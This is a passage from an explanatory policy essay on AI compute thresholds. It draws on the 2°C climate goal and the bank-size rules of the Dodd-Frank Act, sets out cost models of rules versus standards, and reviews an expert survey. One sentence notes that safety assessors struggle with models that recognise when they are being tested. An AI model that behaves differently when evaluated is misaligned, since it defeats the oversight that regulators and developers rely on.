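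Governments or developers could, however, penalize anyone who crosses an arbitrary line. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such penalties turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because each country wants to join if it expects the others to. AI developers could agree that if one of them crosses a limit, all the others will stop observing it. A government could fine a company that crosses the limit, or cut off its supply of chips.

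The experiments support a precise line once there is a penalty. By the formula above, the loss needed to sustain cooperation is €0.95 for each chip in the range of uncertainty about the threshold. A range of 20 chips requires a loss of €19, and a range of 100 requires €95. Developers who dispute where a line is would similarly need a heavier penalty to keep them behind it. Two defensible counts of the same model's compute can differ by a fifth, but companies would probably disagree much more about a standard such as "adequate safeguards".

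### The 2°C goal

In papers from the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus remarked that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* describes the remark as tangential. Nordhaus called his own way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion, according to *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010).

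An international advisory group revived the 2°C figure in 1990, as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. In 1995, the German government's advisers calculated the same figure differently. They took the highest global average temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years, 16.1°C, and added half a degree of tolerance to get a limit of 16.6°C. That was 1.3°C above the average at the time, and the world had already warmed by 0.7°C, which makes a total of exactly 2°C. A full degree of tolerance would have made it 2.5°C.

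European environment ministers adopted the 2°C goal in 1996, its first appearance in politics according to Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*. The G8 governments endorsed it in 2009, as did the Copenhagen Accord later that year.

Jaeger and Jaeger looked for a calculation that would justify a 2°C limit on warming over nearby temperatures and did not find one. Different parts of the climate system may reach breaking point at different temperatures. Cost-benefit estimates depend on disputed assumptions, and Nordhaus's later model put the best limit at about 3.5°C. The Jaegers still defend the 2°C goal as a focal point, and compare it to the 50 km/h speed limit in European cities.

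The spread of the 2°C goal is good evidence that a number can win wide acceptance without a strong justification, although many of the people who accepted it thought it had one. The Copenhagen Accord cites "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, while scientists, as the Jaegers observe, treated the limit as a political matter. Compute thresholds benefit less from a belief that science supports them, because critics such as Hooker have pointed out from early on that no government explained them.

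Governments agreed at Cancún in 2010 that they might have to tighten the 2°C goal to 1.5°C, although the Jaegers thought 2 was "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5". The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits them to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure because rising seas threaten their existence. The roundness of 2 did not settle the matter once some countries had a strong reason to want another number. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, asks why the goal should not be 3, 2.5 or 1°C. People who dislike a compute threshold can ask the same kind of question, and they can already point to two precedents, 10^25 and 10^26.

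Agreement on a number did much less to change what countries did. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg judged that the pledges made under the Copenhagen Accord virtually guaranteed that the world would miss 2°C. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 385 parts per million in 2008 to about 400 in 2013 and has continued to rise. Annual emissions were higher in 2024 than when the European ministers adopted the goal. Emissions might have grown even faster without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, but the students did buy more chips when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

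The 2°C target is hard to apply partly because it describes a result that all countries produce together. A driver can follow a speed limit of 50 directly, but a government cannot work out from the 2°C target how much coal its power stations may burn. Each country can endorse the goal and argue that the others should make the cuts. With a limit on training runs, such as Nardo's growth target, each developer knows what it may do, so the limit should be easier to apply.

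### What mistakes cost

A threshold that everyone understands can still let dangerous models through. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) provides an economic method for weighing such problems. Legislators have to decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, so good rules cost more to write. Standards cost more to apply, because a court or regulator has to decide each case and companies have to pay advisers to predict the outcome.

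If a good rule costs F more to design than a standard but saves s in each case, the rule is cheaper when there are more than F/s cases. Speed limits apply to millions of journeys a day, so working them out in advance is worth the expense. A standard is better when the conduct is rare, because legislators writing a rule would be paying to settle questions that hardly ever come up.

Few models are trained near the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new ones a year. Suppose a well-researched rule costs $30 million more to design than a standard, but each decision under the standard costs $1 million more. The rule would recover its extra cost after 30 models, or about two years. By then, more efficient algorithms may have made it outdated.

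This reasoning counts against carefully designed rules more than arbitrary ones. Choosing the 10^26 threshold seems to have taken little effort, and copying it took legislators almost none. An arbitrary number is easy to set and apply, so its main drawback is the mistakes it causes.

Kaplow also points out that when to decide is a separate choice from how complicated to make the law. Legislators could reduce the mistakes without leaving the decision to a regulator's later judgement by writing a more detailed rule, as Biden's order did with its lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

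An invented case shows how the mistakes compare with the savings. Suppose that developers train 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Regulators who review every model above a compute threshold miss 2 of the dangerous ones and needlessly review 12 harmless ones. Regulators who apply a standard have to assess all 100 models, but they miss only 1 and needlessly review 4. If each miss costs m, each needless review r and each assessment a, the costs are

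rule: 2m + 12r

standard: m + 4r + 100a

This leaves out the reviews of dangerous models, which are necessary under either system. The rule is cheaper when

m + 8r < 100a

If an assessment costs $1 million and a needless review costs $2 million, the rule is cheaper as long as missing a dangerous model costs less than $84 million on average. Most missed models may never cause a disaster, so that average depends on the chance that one does. For a disaster that costs $1 billion, the figure in California's law, the standard becomes cheaper once that chance exceeds 8.4 per cent. For one that costs $200 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's idea of severe harm, the threshold is about 1 in 2,400. Very large harms therefore favour the standard, even when assessments are expensive.

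That conclusion relies on the assessors catching one more dangerous model than the compute threshold does. If both miss 2, the harm from a miss no longer affects the comparison, and the rule does better whenever 8r is less than 100a. If the assessors miss 3, greater harm per miss favours the rule. Assessors have trouble with saturated tests and with models that recognise when they are being tested, so their advantage over a simple count of operations is plausible but far from guaranteed.

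The sums also omit the benefit of coordination. If a predictable line is worth K, the rule is cheaper when

m + 8r < 100a + K

For a threshold that only triggers a report, K is small, since a shared line mostly saves paperwork and makes planning easier. For a ceiling that prevents a race between developers, K could be very large, perhaps larger than every other term. But that benefit depends on developers stopping at the ceiling, so anyone who uses a large K to justify a crude threshold first needs to show why developers would obey it.

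### The case for standards

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the AI developer Cohere, accepts that numerical thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, where researchers have established a direct link between the measure and the harm. It argues that nobody has established such a link for compute, and that developers may design models around the threshold instead of making them safer.

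Medicine also uses arbitrary lines. Doctors classify newborns under 2,500 grams as having low birth weight, though a baby of 2,490 grams is in much the same condition as one of 2,510. But doctors have good evidence that risk rises as weight falls, so they know roughly what they lose by putting the line at a round number. Regulators have no comparable evidence about the risk from models trained with more or less than 10^26 operations.

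A standard removes the incentive to stay just below a number. A developer that is unsure what "reasonable care" requires may run more tests than a court would have demanded. So a vague standard can make a single company more careful while making it harder for several companies to predict one another. The added care may matter more to a government that can inspect and punish each company separately, but predictability matters more to rivals who are each deciding whether to hold back.

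### How long the $50 billion bank threshold lasted

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* finds no natural cut-off near that figure, because each bank is only a little larger than the next. The danger of a bank's failure depends mostly on its complexity and its ties to other firms. Size correlates imperfectly with both, but regulators can measure it easily. Lawmakers use training compute for much the same reasons.

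The threshold lasted eight years before Congress voted in 2018 to raise it to $250 billion in two stages. *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*, a legal summary, reports that the bill passed the House 258 to 159 and the Senate 67 to 31, with substantial support from both parties.

Inflation and economic growth gradually push more banks over a fixed threshold, but this does not seem to have been the main problem. Hou and Warusawitharana found in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (2018) that the number of banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets rose between 2009 and 2017, while the number above $50 billion did not. At 2 per cent inflation, a $50 billion threshold falls by about 15 per cent in real terms over eight years, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability can fall tenfold in one or two years.

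The pressure came from people who thought the threshold covered banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. If they were right, the threshold had been too low from the start. Good Morning America reports that Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Gregory Becker, was among those who called for lighter rules.

Banks close to a threshold have the strongest reasons to care about it. Hou and Warusawitharana compared the number of banks up to 20 per cent below each threshold with the number up to 20 per cent above it.

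| Size | Banks just below for each bank just above, 2003–2006 | The same, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, where stress tests began | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion, where no major rule began | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion, where stricter supervision began | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The unchanged ratio at $25 billion suggests that the rules caused the bunching elsewhere. The evidence is much stronger at $10 billion than at $50 billion, where the later ratio comes from only about five banks at a time.

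When Congress did move the line, it chose $250 billion, a number banks already knew because regulators were using it to decide which banks had to follow some of the strictest international rules on capital and liquidity. This fits Schelling's account of bargaining. If American legislators abandon 10^26, they are more likely to choose 10^25 or 10^27 than a number in between.

A standard in the same law did not last as well. A council of regulators could designate any nonbank financial firm for stricter supervision if the firm's failure might threaten the financial system. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, MetLife and Prudential Financial. A court struck down the MetLife decision, and by the end of 2017 the council had released AIG and GE Capital. In 2023, the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reported that no such firms remained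 under designation. That does not necessarily mean the standard failed, since GE Capital had sold off much of its business before the council released it. But a company could challenge its designation in court, whereas a bank with $60 billion in assets could not plausibly argue that it had less than $50 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with assets of about $200 billion, well above the old threshold but below the new one. This does not prove that raising the threshold caused the failure, because the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and some already applied to this bank.

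The bank threshold lasted eight years, which is short for a banking law but would be long for an AI threshold. Anthropic replaced its promise to stop at a capability level less than two and a half years after making it. The bank threshold had the advantage of being in a statute, so companies that disliked it had to persuade Congress to change it.

### What experts thought of compute thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts from government, business, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published by an Oxford research group. The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

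| Statement, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds need a justification | 1.42 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Countries should harmonise their thresholds | 1.14 |
| Compute should help identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
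| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The surveyed experts disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear most of the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap, but only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector.

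The qualities the experts wanted are hard to combine in one line. Training compute does well on verification, which they rated highest, but badly on justification. They also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (average rating 1.47). The researchers took this to mean that regulators should update thresholds often, which would make them harder to harmonise and rely on.

The survey is good evidence that many experts distrust compute as a measure of risk. It provides little evidence about compute's value as a focal point, because it included no question about whether a shared but arbitrary number would help rivals predict each other. The survey also took place two years before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used. Had respondents known this, they might have scored compute even lower.

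The researchers analysed a 45-participant public consultation on the same subject. Of these participants, 26 argued that regulators should combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold, 3 thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, and 4 strongly opposed them.

### A number first, then judgement

Most proposals for combining arbitrary lines with nuanced standards use a number to select models and a person to judge them. The EU's version allows judgement about models both above and below its threshold.

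Where the threshold is set matters a great deal in such a system. In the invented case, the compute threshold selected 20 models, of which 8 were dangerous. Suppose regulators now assess those 20 and review only the ones that seem dangerous. If the assessors are as accurate as before, they will wrongly clear about one of the 8, and the threshold has already missed 2 others. A lower threshold that selected 50 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, would do much better. The last column uses the earlier prices for assessments and needless reviews, with m as the cost of a miss in millions of dollars.

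| Method | Dangerous models missed | Needless reviews | Assessments | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 2 | 12 | 0 | 2m + 24 |
| Standard for every model | 1 | 4 | 100 | m + 108 |
| Same threshold, then judgement | about 3 | about 1 | 20 | 3m + 22 |
| Lower threshold, then judgement | about 1 | about 2 | 50 | m + 54 |

The lower threshold with judgement is always cheaper than assessing every model, and cheaper than the threshold alone when a miss costs more than $30 million. Adding judgement without lowering the threshold is poor value here unless a miss costs almost nothing. In reality, some specialised models would escape any practical threshold, so regulators would still need a power like the Commission's to designate models individually.

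Another kind of hybrid combines several measures into one score. International bank regulators use 12 indicators of size, complexity and connections to identify the banks that matter most to the world economy. But the Congressional Research Service found that this score has no point at which a bank clearly becomes dangerous, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2018), by Better Markets, an advocacy group that defended the old threshold, warned that a multi-factor test would be complicated and "largely political". Hooker's proposed risk index for AI would have the same problem, though it might put fewer models on the wrong side of the cut-off.

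Hou and Warusawitharana also suggest requirements that increase gradually with size. An AI law could require more testing for each tenfold increase in compute, with small steps in between. A developer would then gain little by keeping a model just below any threshold, but rivals who wanted to agree on where to stop would have no obvious point to choose.

These hybrids suit triggers, where an authority can make the final decision. They are harder to use for a ceiling that rivals observe voluntarily, because the judgement brings back the uncertainty that ruined cooperation among the students. To avoid this problem with the monitoring milestone in Pachocki's proposal, companies would need to name in advance an evaluator whose verdict they would all accept, or replace the milestone with something more visible, such as an expiry date. An expiry date would be easy to coordinate on, but it would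 end the limit whether or not anyone had learned to monitor the models.
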